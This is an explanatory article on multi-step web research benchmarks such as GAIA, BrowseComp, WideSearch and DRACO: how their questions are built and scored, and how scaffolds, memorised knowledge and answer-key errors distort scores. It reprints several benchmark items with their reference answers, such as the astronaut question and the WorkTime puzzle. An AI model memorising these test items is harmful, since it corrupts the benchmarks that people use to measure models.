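# Measuring language models with multi-step web research tasks, and how scaffolds distort the scores

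## What a web research task asks of a model, and what its score contains

A web research task is a test question for a language model that can use a search engine. The model has to search, open pages, combine what it finds and reply in a fixed form, so that a person or a program can check the reply against a known answer. Researchers collect such questions into benchmarks, run a model on all of them and publish the percentage it got right. A model cannot search or open web pages by itself, so it works inside a program that does both. The percentage therefore depends on that program, the search engine and several other choices as well as on the model, although readers usually take it as a measure of the model alone.

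*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a benchmark for general AI assistants, includes a sample question from its hardest level about NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006. The picture shows two astronauts, one of whom looks much smaller than the other. The model must identify the smaller one's NASA Astronaut Group, then find which member of that group had spent the least time in space as of August 2023, excluding anyone who never flew, and how many minutes that was. The answer must be a surname, a semicolon and a number, and the correct one is "White; 5876".

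### One question, step by step

The question's annotator listed twelve steps for solving it. *OWL* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reprints them beside a run in which the paper's own system answered incorrectly. A model has to do much the same work, though it may take different steps.

Pasting the whole question into a search engine rarely works. Mialon and colleagues tried that with the GAIA questions and, from the first page of results, could answer 7.4% of those at the easiest level and none of the rest. So the model first has to split the question into parts (the picture, the astronaut, the group, the flight times) and write a query for the first unknown. *Exploring Information Seeking Agent Consolidation* (2026) calls this skill query decomposition. The typical error is a plan that omits a necessary step. For another GAIA question, which required matching the tables in a spreadsheet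 to the papers they came from, the system in *OWL* planned to compare the tables with a bibliography but not to read the papers.

The search tool then returns a ranked list, often of ten entries, each with a title, an address and a short excerpt. The model has to judge from the excerpts which page to open. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) traces by hand a run in which the list included three of the four pages with the evidence for the right answer, the Taj-ul-Masajid. The agent opened none of them and answered "Faisal Mosque". If nothing on the list looks promising, the model needs a new query, and lightly rewording the old one is usually not enough. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) found that, on collections of documents, effective agents follow a failed search with a substantially different query.

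Once a page is open, the model has to extract the right fact from it. The NASA page *Apollo 12* (Nemiroff and Bonnell, 2006) explains that Charles "Pete" Conrad took the photograph and that Alan Bean's helmet reflects him, so the small figure is Conrad. Both names are on the page, and a model that picks Bean will use the fourteen astronauts NASA selected in 1963 instead of Conrad's group of nine from 1962, and will answer wrongly even if it makes no further mistakes. Hu and colleagues' system made a simpler extraction error when it had to count the rule titles in a legal code that contain the word "witnesses". It returned nine, but seven of those titles contain only the singular "witness".

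The model next needs the flight times of all nine members. Leaving one out would be what *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls a candidate scope error. Agents do tend to leave things out, and *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) describes runs that stop with an incomplete list although the agent still had rounds left. When the complete list is sorted from shortest time to longest, the first name is Elliot See, at zero minutes. He is the wrong answer because he died in an accident before he ever flew. The model has to check him against the conditions in the question, drop him and move on to Ed White, at 4 days, 1 hour and 56 minutes. The run in *OWL* failed at this step. The system had collected the times correctly, with a note that See never flew, but counted him anyway.

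White's time has to be right to the minute, so a second source is worth checking, but sources do not always agree. For a GAIA question about Pietro Murano's first paper, Hu and colleagues found one title on Murano's website and a different one on Google Scholar. Either title is defensible, but only the one on Murano's website matches the reference answer. A model that accepts the first page it finds will get such questions right or wrong by luck.

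The remaining steps are to calculate the minutes and format the answer. Four days are 5,760 minutes, and another hour and 56 minutes bring the total to 5,876. An answer can lose the point because of its format alone. On a question about a video game record, the system in *OWL* found two conflicting times, chose the better-documented one, 1:41.614, and then replied 1:41.61. The question came with instructions to round to hundredths of a second, but the example in them had three decimals, as does the reference answer. The astronaut question has a similar problem. Mialon and colleagues print it with an instruction to use commas as thousands separators and a reference answer that has none, so whether "White; 5,876" earns credit depends on how the scoring program normalizes the two strings.

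All of these failures score zero, so two models with the same score may lack quite different skills. The mix of failures also varies by benchmark. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) assigned each failed run to the stage where it went wrong. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of deliberately hard-to-find facts, about 78% of the failures came before the agent had found a reliable direction for its search. On GAIA the figure was around 6%, and more of the runs failed later, when the agent had to put the evidence together.

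### The model, the scaffold and the ReAct loop

In a web research task, the model itself only takes in text and produces text. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, which hosts many open models and benchmarks, describes a model as having no memory between calls and no loop. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a search engine, a page reader or a calculator. The model can only write a request to use one. A separate program has to read the request, run the tool and put the result into the text of the next call.

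That program is the scaffold, which many people call a harness. It also supplies the instructions and tool descriptions, and controls what the model sees at each step and when the run stops. Hugging Face reserves "scaffold" for the instructions, descriptions and formats, and "harness" for the part that handles execution. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the two words as synonyms. The broader sense, which covers both parts, is more practical for interpreting scores because a change in either part can change the result.

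The basic scaffold is the ReAct loop, from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. The model writes a thought, for instance that it now needs the members of Conrad's group. Then it writes an action, such as a search. The scaffold carries out the action and returns an observation, the search results. Thought, action and observation all go onto the end of one growing text, the context, and the model reads the whole of it before it writes the next thought. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer. In symbols, with $o$ for observations and $a$ for actions, the context at step $t$ is

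$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

A thought is an extra kind of action, $\hat{a}_t$, that is added to the context, giving $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, so it can influence everything the model writes later. It doesn't change the outside world or return an observation.

The original ReAct tools were deliberately weak. One returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, or five similar titles if the article did not exist; another found the next sentence containing a given string; a third ended the run with an answer. Yao and colleagues read 50 failed runs and attributed 23% of them to searches that returned nothing useful. They also noticed that the model often repeated the same thoughts and actions. A year earlier, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, had trained GPT-3 to search, click and quote in a text-only browser, with a fresh context at every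 step and a written summary as its only memory. ReAct instead appends each step to the context, and Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, call it the default on which current agent systems have largely converged.

Appending everything uses up the model's context window, which is the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can take in at once. Nine astronaut biographies and the search results that led to them take up a lot of space, and most of that text is irrelevant to the answer. Once the window is full, the scaffold has to delete or shorten something, or the run ends.

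A run's trajectory is the full record of the model's reasoning, its tool calls and everything they returned. A reader can use it to see that a run failed on Elliot See and not on Alan Bean. Most scores are based only on the final answer.

### GAIA

Much of the evidence on scaffolds comes from GAIA, a benchmark of 466 English questions that its creators and paid annotators wrote by hand. Each question has one short answer, and the annotators had to make sure the answer did not appear on the web in plain text. Two other annotators then independently answered each draft question. Of the 623 drafts, 68% passed unchanged, and the creators corrected or dropped the rest. Not all of the questions are strictly web research tasks. Some come with a spreadsheet, an image or an audio file, and a few are logic puzzles.

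The three levels are based loosely on how much work the annotators had to do. Level 1 takes at most one tool and about five steps, Level 2 takes roughly five to ten steps and a mix of tools, and Level 3 has no upper limit.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 146 | 245 | 75 |
| Questions with public answers | 53 | 86 | 26 |
| Average time for a person (minutes) | 6.8 | 10.5 | 17.7 |
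| People's accuracy | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |

Mialon and colleagues announced 166 questions with public answers and 300 with hidden ones, but the released files contain 165 and 301, the counts that *SCOPE* (2025) gives. The questions with public answers form the validation set. The rest form the test set, on which Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* ranks systems. Researchers who want to try many scaffolds and examine the failures need the answers, so scaffold studies generally use the 165 validation questions, whose answers have been on the web for years.

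The model is prompted to end its response with "FINAL ANSWER" and a number, a few words or a comma-separated list. A program then compares this with the reference answer, allowing for small differences in notation, so scoring needs no human or second model. In 2023, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. Steel.dev, a site that tracks leaderboards, now lists a best score of 92.36%, which leaves little room to distinguish the strongest systems. The site also notes that it ranks whole setups, not base models.

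The first results also varied with the scaffold and tools given to the model. On Level 1, GPT-4 scored 9.1% alone, 14.4% inside an early scaffold called AutoGPT, and 30.3% with plugins that testers picked by hand for each question.

### The attribution problem

A configuration is a complete test setup: the model, scaffold, tools, search engine, search budget and judge. The search budget is a limit on turns, tool calls or tokens. The judge is a language model that many benchmarks use instead of string matching to decide whether an answer is right. A score measures the whole configuration. If two configurations differ only in the model, any gap between their scores comes from the model or from chance. If they differ in several parts, the two scores alone are not enough to work out how much each part contributed to the gap.

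The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran GAIA's validation questions with 14 models and two scaffolds. Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8% on a high reasoning setting in the leaderboard's own scaffold, and GPT-5 scored 62.8% on a medium setting in a scaffold called Open Deep Research. That two-point lead doesn't show that Claude Opus 4 is the better model, because the scaffolds and reasoning settings also differed. In Open Deep Research, Claude Opus 4 scored 57.6%, five points less than GPT-5. This comparison is also imperfect, because that Claude Opus 4 result isn't listed with the high reasoning setting.

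Zhu and colleagues call this an identification problem and trace it through every layer around the model. Some causes are small, such as how a scaffold handles a stray comma in a tool call. A scaffold with a strict parser counts the call as a failure, while one with a lenient parser repairs it. Other causes are large, such as instructions that run to about 200 words in one scaffold and 2,000 in another. By 2026, researchers widely accepted that such differences matter. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that one model's accuracy varied by as much as 28 percentage points between scaffolds.

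Whether this is a defect depends on how the score is used. Mialon and colleagues knew that GAIA does not attribute errors to particular parts of a system. They defended this choice on the grounds that future models might take over functions that separate tools then performed, which would make a benchmark tied to one division of labour outdated. Someone choosing between two finished products can reasonably accept this, since they will use the whole configuration. The score becomes misleading when a reader treats the gap between two products as a measure of the models inside them.

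Putting both models into the same scaffold helps, but the effect of one part can still depend on another, which statisticians call an interaction. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Plain ReAct loop | Scaffold with a separate planner |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 70% |
| Model B | 55% | 60% |

The planner adds 20 points to Model A but only 5 to Model B, perhaps because Model B already plans well without help. Model B wins in the plain loop and Model A wins with the planner, and both results are valid. If the planner had added 20 points to both, Model B would lead by 5 points in either scaffold, and the choice of scaffold would not affect the ranking.

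Score gaps are harder to attribute when a scaffold helps one model more than another. Suppose Model A scores 70% with a planner and 50% in a plain loop, while Model B scores 60% with the planner and 55% in the plain loop. If one laboratory reports only Model A with the planner and another reports only Model B in the plain loop, the reported gap is 15 points. Comparing the models with the planner attributes 10 of those points to the model and 5 to the scaffold. Comparing them in the plain loop attributes minus 5 to the model and 20 to the scaffold. Both calculations are correct. Testing the two models in one shared scaffold supplies only one of the two unreported scores, and shows only which model does better in that scaffold.

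## How short-answer search questions are built

GAIA's astronaut question names a picture and leads from there to an astronaut, a group and a flight time. In April 2025 OpenAI released BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that people wrote by working backward from the answer. The answers are short, such as a name or a year, but finding one can require searching dozens of websites. BrowseComp has since become a standard test of search, and Steel.dev lists scores for 104 systems on it.

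### Writing a question backwards

OpenAI's human trainers wrote the questions in BrowseComp. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research*, a trainer began with a fact that had one short, indisputable answer and would not change over time. The trainer then described it by several characteristics, each shared by many other things, so that only the combination leads to the answer. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark* adds that trainers chose subjects they knew and combined criteria to make a second valid answer less likely.

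A draft question also had to be difficult. Trainers confirmed that GPT-4o (with and without browsing), the reasoning model o1 and an early version of Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for long web searches, all failed to answer it. They also ran five Google searches and checked that the answer was not on the first page of results. They aimed for questions that would take most people more than ten minutes. According to *LakeQA* (2026), they added criteria if another person found the answer faster.

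*K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean benchmark in the same style, names the two forms these questions take. In a multi-hop question, such as the astronaut one, the solver needs each finding to look for the next. A parallel-branching question gives several independent clues about one thing, and the solver has to find whatever fits all of them. Of the 300 questions in the benchmark's verified set, 160 are multi-hop and 140 are parallel-branching.

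### One question, from clue to answer

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which follows BrowseComp's design but uses recent facts, includes a question about a software product with a security vulnerability. The solver has to give the product's exact name from these clues:

- The name comes from a term to do with labour.
- That term was the subject of a technical report by a world health agency whose acronym is also an English question word. The report came out about three years before a total solar eclipse in North America.
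- The developer is Canadian, and its name contains a word for a bird that builds a home.

The agency is the WHO. The eclipse is probably the one of April 2024, which puts the report in 2021, although a solver might also have to try the 2017 eclipse. In 2021 the WHO and the International Labour Organization published estimates of deaths caused by long working hours. The product's name should therefore relate to working time, but that leaves many time-tracking programs. A bird that builds a nest is a nester, and a Canadian company named NesterSoft sells an employee-monitoring program called WorkTime, which is the reference answer.

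Writing this question was much easier than solving it. The author could start with WorkTime and find the company's name and country on its developer's website. A solver can't work in reverse, because no page lists software companies whose names resemble birds. A search engine mostly matches words and meanings, and the question doesn't contain the words that appear on the useful pages.

Checking a proposed answer is easy too. Checking one candidate against $k$ clues takes about $k$ lookups, while searching through $N$ candidates can take up to $N \times k$. If there were 500 time-tracking programs and three clues, checking one program would take about three lookups and searching through them all could take up to 1,500. In OpenAI's tests, as reported by Weights & Biases, its Deep Research agent never solved some BrowseComp questions in 64 attempts, but it could find supporting evidence for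 most of these once it had the answer.

People also find the questions hard. Trainers attempted 1,255 of them, found an answer to 29.2% within two hours, and gave up on the rest, according to *Benchmarking Browsing Agents*, a summary from DAIR.AI. Only 86.4% of the answers they found matched the reference, so about a quarter of all attempts ended in the expected answer. In *LiveBrowseComp*, new annotators had to spend at least two hours on a BrowseComp question before giving up, and they solved 30%. These figures depend on patience as well as skill, so people might solve more with more time.

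### The first scores

In OpenAI's first tests, browsing raised GPT-4o's score only from 0.6% to 1.9%. The o1 model, which could not browse, scored nearly 10%, and Deep Research scored 51.5%. GPT-4o could send queries and read pages, but it evidently lacked the skill to pick a useful clue to start from or to change course when a query failed.

However, this contrast reflects more than search skill. Trainers had kept only questions that GPT-4o failed both with and without browsing, which pushed both of its scores towards zero and left little room for a gap between them. OpenAI had also trained Deep Research specifically for tasks of this kind and ran it in a different scaffold, so the 50-point gap is between whole configurations.

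A system with search can score lower than one without it. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) tested over 20 systems on a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp. DeepSeek-R1 scored 23.2% from memory, while DeepSeek's search product in its deep-thinking mode scored 7.6%. The product searched only once per question, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that unreliable pages overrode correct knowledge. This comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of search, because the product came with its own scaffold and only the model without search was told to answer from its own knowledge instead of refusing.

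### The scores in 2026

Scores have since risen above 90%. The ten-agent result in this table comes from the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. Steel.dev collected the other results from the developers' own reports.

| System | Reported | Score | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, ten agents | July 2026 | 93.6% | Pre-release configuration; up to 1 million tokens per agent |
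| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | July 2026 | 92.2% | Four agents in parallel |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 91.5% | One agent; best result at any reasoning effort |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 91.2% | Maximum effort; compaction at 300,000 tokens |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.8% | One agent; maximum effort; compaction at 200,000 tokens; budget of 10 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 90.4% | One model; no further details listed |

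In compaction, the scaffold replaces older material with a shorter version when the context reaches the stated length. Opus 5 could also search, open pages and run code. An older Claude model judged its answers.

The last four rows are too close to rank. They span 1.1 points, or about 14 questions. If the 1,266 questions are a random sample of possible ones, the 95% margin around a score of 91% is

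$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.91 \times 0.09}{1266}} \approx 0.016,$$

or 1.6 points in either direction. The setups differ as well, and the setup can change the order of two models. By the developers' own figures on Steel.dev, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads GPT-5.4 by 85.9% to 82.7%. *LiveBrowseComp* ran both in one scaffold with a 256,000-token limit and no compaction, and there GPT-5.4 led by 72.1% to 67.0%.

BrowseComp scores are now so high that they leave little room to distinguish the strongest systems. That may be why Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer includes the benchmark among its search tests.

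### Artificial questions, and the reward for persistence

Someone who needed to find WorkTime would not describe it with an eclipse and a nesting bird. OpenAI acknowledges the general problem and compares BrowseComp to programming competitions, which test an important part of programming but leave out much of the job. Real research requests are often vague, need a long answer or have no answer. A BrowseComp question is supposed to have exactly one answer, so a model can keep searching until something fits and never has to decide that the question is confused or the evidence is too thin.

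The scoring encourages guessing, because a wrong answer is penalized no more than a missing one. A system still needs some judgment to score well, since one that settled for the first time-tracking program it found would get the WorkTime question wrong. But the scoring gives no credit for stopping at a sensible point or admitting doubt.

BrowseComp does ask for a confidence level with each answer, which gives a separate measure of judgment. Zhou and colleagues do the same and calculate a calibration error. They sort the answers into five bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

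$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{n_i}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_i - \text{conf}_i \rvert$$

$n_i$ is the number of answers in bin $i$, and $N$ is the total. A model that is 90% confident every time and right 20% of the time has an error of 70%. GPT-4o's error on the Chinese questions was 73%, and Deep Research had the lowest at 9%. But on BrowseComp itself, OpenAI found Deep Research badly overconfident. Neither result affects the accuracy scores shown on leaderboards.

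### The possibility of a second correct answer

For questions like this, confirming that an answer fits the clues is much easier than showing that no other answer does. Anyone can check WorkTime against the clues, but ruling out other answers means examining all the other candidates, and the question's writer looked at only one.

Some faulty questions got through. OpenAI removed 21 of the original 1,287 because their reference answers were ambiguous or wrong. In the human trial, about 50 of the participants' answers differed from the reference answers, and some of those may have been valid alternatives. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), which pairs BrowseComp questions with a fixed document collection, reports more problems. One question asks for a book whose author later returned to acting, but the author and the actor are different people with the same name. Other questions have several well-supported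 answers.

*FineVerify* (2026) gives a rough error rate. Its system flagged suspicious cases among 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions, two of the paper's authors inspected each one independently, and they agreed on 10 errors, a rate of 5%. There may be more, since nobody inspected the unflagged questions. At the same rate, BrowseComp would have about 63 faulty questions. Claude Opus 5 missed about 116 questions in its single-agent run. A model may still score a point on a faulty question by giving the reference answer, but errors in the answer key could account for a good part of the gap between its 91% score and 100%.

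### What BrowseComp-ZH changes

BrowseComp-ZH has 289 questions about the Chinese web, written in Chinese by ten annotators. Zhou and colleagues did not translate the English questions because translations often turn into simple keyword matches, and because Chinese sources are spread across platforms with inconsistent naming. Annotators searched for each question on Baidu, Bing and Google, using three keyword combinations per engine, and revised the question if the answer appeared on the first page of results for any search.

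The bigger change is a systematic search for other valid answers. The team started with 480 drafts and dropped 76 that another annotator could solve within ten minutes using only search engines. Several strong AI systems then answered the remaining 404, and annotators checked whether any different answer also met every condition. This removed another 115 questions, or 28% of the 404. BrowseComp's rate may be lower, since its trainers may have written more precise questions, but the result shows how often careful question writers overlook alternatives.

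Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they still can't guarantee that each question has only one correct answer. One of their published examples asks for a television drama, *Love of Parents*, whose leading man appeared at China's Spring Festival Gala "six years later". It is unclear which year to count from. The only year in the question is 1993, when one of the actresses began her career.

### Right answers from memory

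A model can also answer correctly from memory, without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* gave models four attempts at each BrowseComp question without any tools, and counted the question as solved if any attempt was right. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% this way and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 20.4%. With search, MiniMax gained 28.5 points to reach 73.0%, and DeepSeek gained 49.4 to reach 69.8%. MiniMax finished slightly ahead even though search helped it far less. Both models also did far better from memory than GPT-4o did in 2025, but the comparison favors them because they had four attempts per question instead of one.

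In a second experiment, models searched a collection from which the researchers had removed every document that supported the right answer. Six models averaged 26.1% with no tools and 6.2% with this search. *LiveBrowseComp* interprets the drop as a sign that models mainly use search to confirm their own guesses and struggle when they find no confirmation. The drop could also reflect reasonable caution, since a careful researcher might abandon a guess after finding no support for it, and the scoring would count that as a failure.

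The benchmark's own questions are better evidence that memory matters. All 335 depend on facts from the 90 days before it was built, and every model answered fewer than 2% of them without tools. With search, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The new questions don't seem to be harder in general, because people solved 31% of them and 30% of BrowseComp's. DeepSeek v3.2 ranked last on BrowseComp but sixth on the new benchmark, so BrowseComp's ranking probably reflects in part what the models already knew.

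### Measuring the steps as well as the answer

Suppose one system confirms all three clues about WorkTime, and another produces the name from memory and checks only that the developer is Canadian. Both get full marks, so a researcher has to look at the trajectories to tell them apart.

One method is to trace where each search query came from. *LiveBrowseComp* did this on BrowseComp-Plus and found that, for every model, more than half of the queries started from information in the model's own reasoning instead of a retrieved page. It also measured how often each model used supporting evidence within three rounds of retrieving it, and the highest rate was 32.2%. Distinguishing evidence a model retrieved but didn't use from evidence it never retrieved shows whether it needs to get better at reading or searching.

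BrowseComp-Plus also labels the documents that contain the evidence, so researchers can measure how many of them a system retrieved. However, *From Crawled to Published* (2025) points out that the collection repeats each answer in several documents, typically two and sometimes as many as ten, and any one copy is enough. A system that stops after the first copy would score lower on this measure than one that collects them all.

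Another option is to turn the clues into sub-questions and check each one separately, as *FineVerify* does. This can expose an answer that meets only some of the conditions, but each check is itself a web search and can go wrong. In one case the candidate answer, Finland, was correct, but the check for one clue returned "not found". The evidence was on the page but appeared only after a click that did not change the page's address.

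## How tables, lists and cited reports are scored

A BrowseComp answer is either right or wrong. Many research requests need a longer answer, such as a list of every job opening that meets certain conditions, or a report comparing several companies. Such an answer can be partly right, so a benchmark needs rules for how much to lower the score for a missing row, a wrong cell or an unsupported claim.

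### Filling in a table

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 200 table-filling tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. Each task gives a question and a set of column headings, and the system has to work out which rows belong in the table and fill in every cell. One task asks for all of Taylor Swift's tour concerts from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, concert name, country, city and venue. Its reference table has 533 rows and 2,665 cells.

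None of those facts is hard to find alone, but there are many. The tasks started as real user questions, which annotators rewrote to remove ambiguity and then answered by hand. Wong and colleagues dropped any question that a model could answer completely without tools, along with any that took an annotator less than ten minutes or fewer than ten web pages. When they timed people on 100 of the final tasks, each table took an average of 2.3 hours and 44 web pages.

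To score a response, a program first reads it as a table and checks the columns. It then pairs each row with a row of the reference table, using one or more key columns (the date, in the concert task). Finally, it compares the paired rows cell by cell, with a separate rule for each column. Concert dates must match exactly after some tidying, while a language model decides whether two venue names refer to the same place.

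### Success rate, row F1 and item F1

The strictest score is the success rate, the share of tasks with a perfect table. If $P_i$ is the table a system returned for task $i$ and $G_i$ is the reference table, then over $N$ tasks

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[P_i = G_i].$$

The other two scores give partial credit. Precision is the share of what the system returned that is correct, and recall is the share of the reference that the system found. F1 combines them:

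$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2c}{n + g}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of entries returned, $g$ is the number in the reference and $c$ is the number of returned entries that are correct. The entries are whole rows for row F1 and single cells for item F1. A row is correct only if all of its cells are.

A task might ask for the first four Apollo missions that landed people on the Moon, with the year and commander of each, and a system might return three rows.

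| Reference | Response | Correct cells |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 11, 1969, Neil Armstrong | Apollo 11, 1969, Neil Armstrong | 3 |
| Apollo 12, 1969, Pete Conrad | Apollo 12, 1969, Alan Bean | 2 |
| Apollo 14, 1971, Alan Shepard | Apollo 14, 1971, Alan Shepard | 3 |
| Apollo 15, 1971, David Scott | (missing) | 0 |

The table doesn't fully match the reference, so it adds nothing to the success rate. Two of the three returned rows are correct and the reference has four, so row F1 is $2 \times 2 / (3 + 4)$, or 57%. Eight of the nine returned cells are correct and the reference has twelve, so item F1 is $2 \times 8 / (9 + 12)$, or 76%. If the system had also returned a row for Apollo 13, which never landed, row F1 would fall to 50% and item F1 to 67%.

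### Why perfect tables are so rare

If each cell is right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, a table of $k$ cells is perfect with probability $0.98^k$, which is 36% for 50 cells and 13% for 100. Wong and colleagues put the average English task at about 940 cells, and at that size the probability is less than one in a hundred million. To get half of such tables perfect, a system would need to get 99.93% of cells right.

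Real errors are not independent. A model that overlooks one page may lose a whole block of rows, and one that misunderstands a column heading may get the entire column wrong. When errors cluster, more tables have none, so success rates are higher than the formula predicts. They were still very low in 2025, as these averages over four runs show.

| | Success rate | Row F1 | Item F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
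| OpenAI o3, one agent | 4.5% | 34.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one agent | 2.3% | 31.7% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one agent | 0.4% | 20.7% | 41.3% |
| OpenAI o3, several agents | 5.1% | 37.8% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, commercial product | 4.3% | 36.6% | 59.1% |
| One person working alone | 20.0% | 69.2% | 82.4% |

The human row is based on only 20 tables, two filled in by each of ten people, who could use any tools, including AI assistants. Four of the tables were perfect. According to Wong and colleagues, several people checking one another's work can get close to 100%. The method partly guarantees this, because the reference tables were produced by the same kind of cross-checking.

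The choice of score can also decide which model looks better. With one agent, o3 beats Claude Sonnet 4 on success rate and row F1 but trails it by five points on item F1. Sonnet 4 got more cells right but fewer complete rows. In every task subset, recall was well below precision, so the systems' main problem was leaving things out.

Scores have since risen a great deal. *SearchOS-V1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.3% item F1 and 56.5% row F1 for the model GLM-5 in a multi-agent scaffold, using the best of three runs on each task. Picking the best run requires the reference table, so a user would usually get something worse. OpenRouter (2026), a service that provides access to many models, lists a top score of 84.0% from August 2026, for GPT-5.6 Sol with a budget of 25 search turns. This score is item F1 and is slightly above the human one. It isn't the share of tables that were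 perfect, although OpenRouter describes WideSearch as counting a task only when every cell matches.

### Tables with a hidden subject

A WideSearch question usually names its subject, so the system knows where to start. *DeepWideSearch* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines such tasks with the clue-solving of BrowseComp. For 85 of its 220 questions, the researchers took a puzzle from an existing benchmark and asked for a table about its answer. One describes a Chinese athlete who was the first men's singles Olympic champion after a rule change in his sport. The solver has to identify the badminton player Lin Dan and then list his competition results from 2010 to 2020. The other 135 questions are WideSearch tasks in which a riddle replaces the subject's name.

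Two extra scores are meant to show where a system fails. Core entity accuracy measures how often it identifies the hidden subject, and column F1 covers only the columns that identify each row. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working without tools, identified the subject 74% of the time. Its column F1 was 45%, its item F1 32% and its row F1 15%, and it produced a perfect table in 0.9% of runs. These scores suggest that most of the loss came after identifying the subject. Search agents identified the subject more often than models without tools, but often filled in the table less well.

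However, these intermediate scores may be unsound. *WebSwarm* (2026), which tests a multi-agent search system on the same benchmark, calls them "highly unreliable" and reports only the table scores. One possible difficulty appears in the Lin Dan question, where no column contains the player's name, so a grader looking only at the table would have to infer from the results whether the system had the right person.

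### Lists of unknown length

Other benchmarks ask for a list instead of a table. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) has 900 questions, written by hand, across 17 fields. The solver rarely knows how many entries a list should have, a problem that single-answer questions don't pose. Someone who has found eight matching companies has to decide whether to look for a ninth, and whether to include a doubtful one.

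F1 rewards a certain amount of guessing here. Suppose a system adds one more entry that has probability $p$ of being correct. Its expected score becomes $2(c + p)/(n + 1 + g)$, which is higher than before whenever

$$p > \frac{c}{n + g} = \frac{F_1}{2}.$$

A system with an F1 of 80% gains on average by including any candidate it rates as more than 40% likely to be correct. At an F1 of 34%, the threshold drops to 17%. A lawyer or doctor who needs a reliable list would probably want a much higher threshold. Under strict scoring, however, a single wrong addition makes an otherwise perfect answer fail.

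GISA, a 2026 benchmark of 373 English questions, uses four answer formats: a single item, a set, a list and a table. A program can check each against a fixed answer. Zhang and colleagues ran several scaffolds on it with the same model, and the scaffolds' ranking depended on the answer format. On lists, a plain ReAct loop scored 67.1% and a scaffold that plans first scored 53.8%. On sets, the planning scaffold scored higher, with 63.1% to ReAct's 61.6%.

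The single-item scores in that comparison need more caution. The six scaffolds scored 0%, 16.7%, 16.7%, 33.3%, 50% and 50%. All are multiples of one sixth, which suggests there were only about six such questions, in which case one more correct answer would raise a scaffold's score by about 17 percentage points.

### Records with evidence attached

A fixed answer key works for a list of Taylor Swift's past concerts, because that list won't change. It works less well for a request such as "find former research heads at drug companies", because no one has a complete list, so the key could omit people. The AI search company Perplexity released *WANDR* in July 2026, with 500 data-collection tasks of this kind covering about 170,000 records. Each record must come with web pages that support it.

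The grader reopens the cited pages, matches different versions of the same name, removes duplicates and has a language model judge what is left. According to gmagazine, there is no fixed answer key. A system can therefore earn credit for a correct record that the task's writers didn't know about, which BrowseComp's scoring doesn't allow.

The method also has drawbacks. A page may have changed or disappeared by the time the grader opens it, or the evidence may appear only after a click, as in the FineVerify example. Recall is also harder to measure without a complete answer key, because it requires a target or estimate of how many records exist.

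According to gmagazine, Perplexity's own system ranks first, with 0.363 on a lenient version of F1 and 0.133 on a strict one. The grader uses Perplexity's service to open the cited pages. If that service can't open a page, the system that cited it may lose credit, and Perplexity's system is probably less likely than its rivals to rely on such pages. The ranking may still be right, and Perplexity has published the tasks and the grading code, so a competitor could rerun the comparison with a different page reader.

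### Long reports and expert rubrics

Two good reports on the same subject may share hardly any sentences, so a long report can't be compared with a reference cell by cell. The usual solution is a rubric, a list of specific things a report should or should not contain. *DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark from Perplexity, has a rubric for each of its 100 tasks, written with the help of 26 experts, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts.

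The tasks began as difficult requests from Perplexity's users. A language model anonymized them and made them more specific and broader. For each task, an expert spent 45 to 60 minutes drafting a rubric with a model's help, and a second expert reviewed it. Perplexity's research product then attempted the task, and if it scored above 90%, the first expert had to revise the rubric. This happened for about 45% of the tasks.

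The average rubric has 39 criteria. About half of them check facts, and the rest cover depth of analysis, presentation and citations. A judge decides whether the report meets each criterion, and each criterion has a weight $w_i$. Faults have negative weights, so a report that contains one loses points. With $m_i = 1$ for a criterion that the report meets and $0$ otherwise, the score is

$$\max\left(0,\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i \max(0, w_i)}\right)\right).$$

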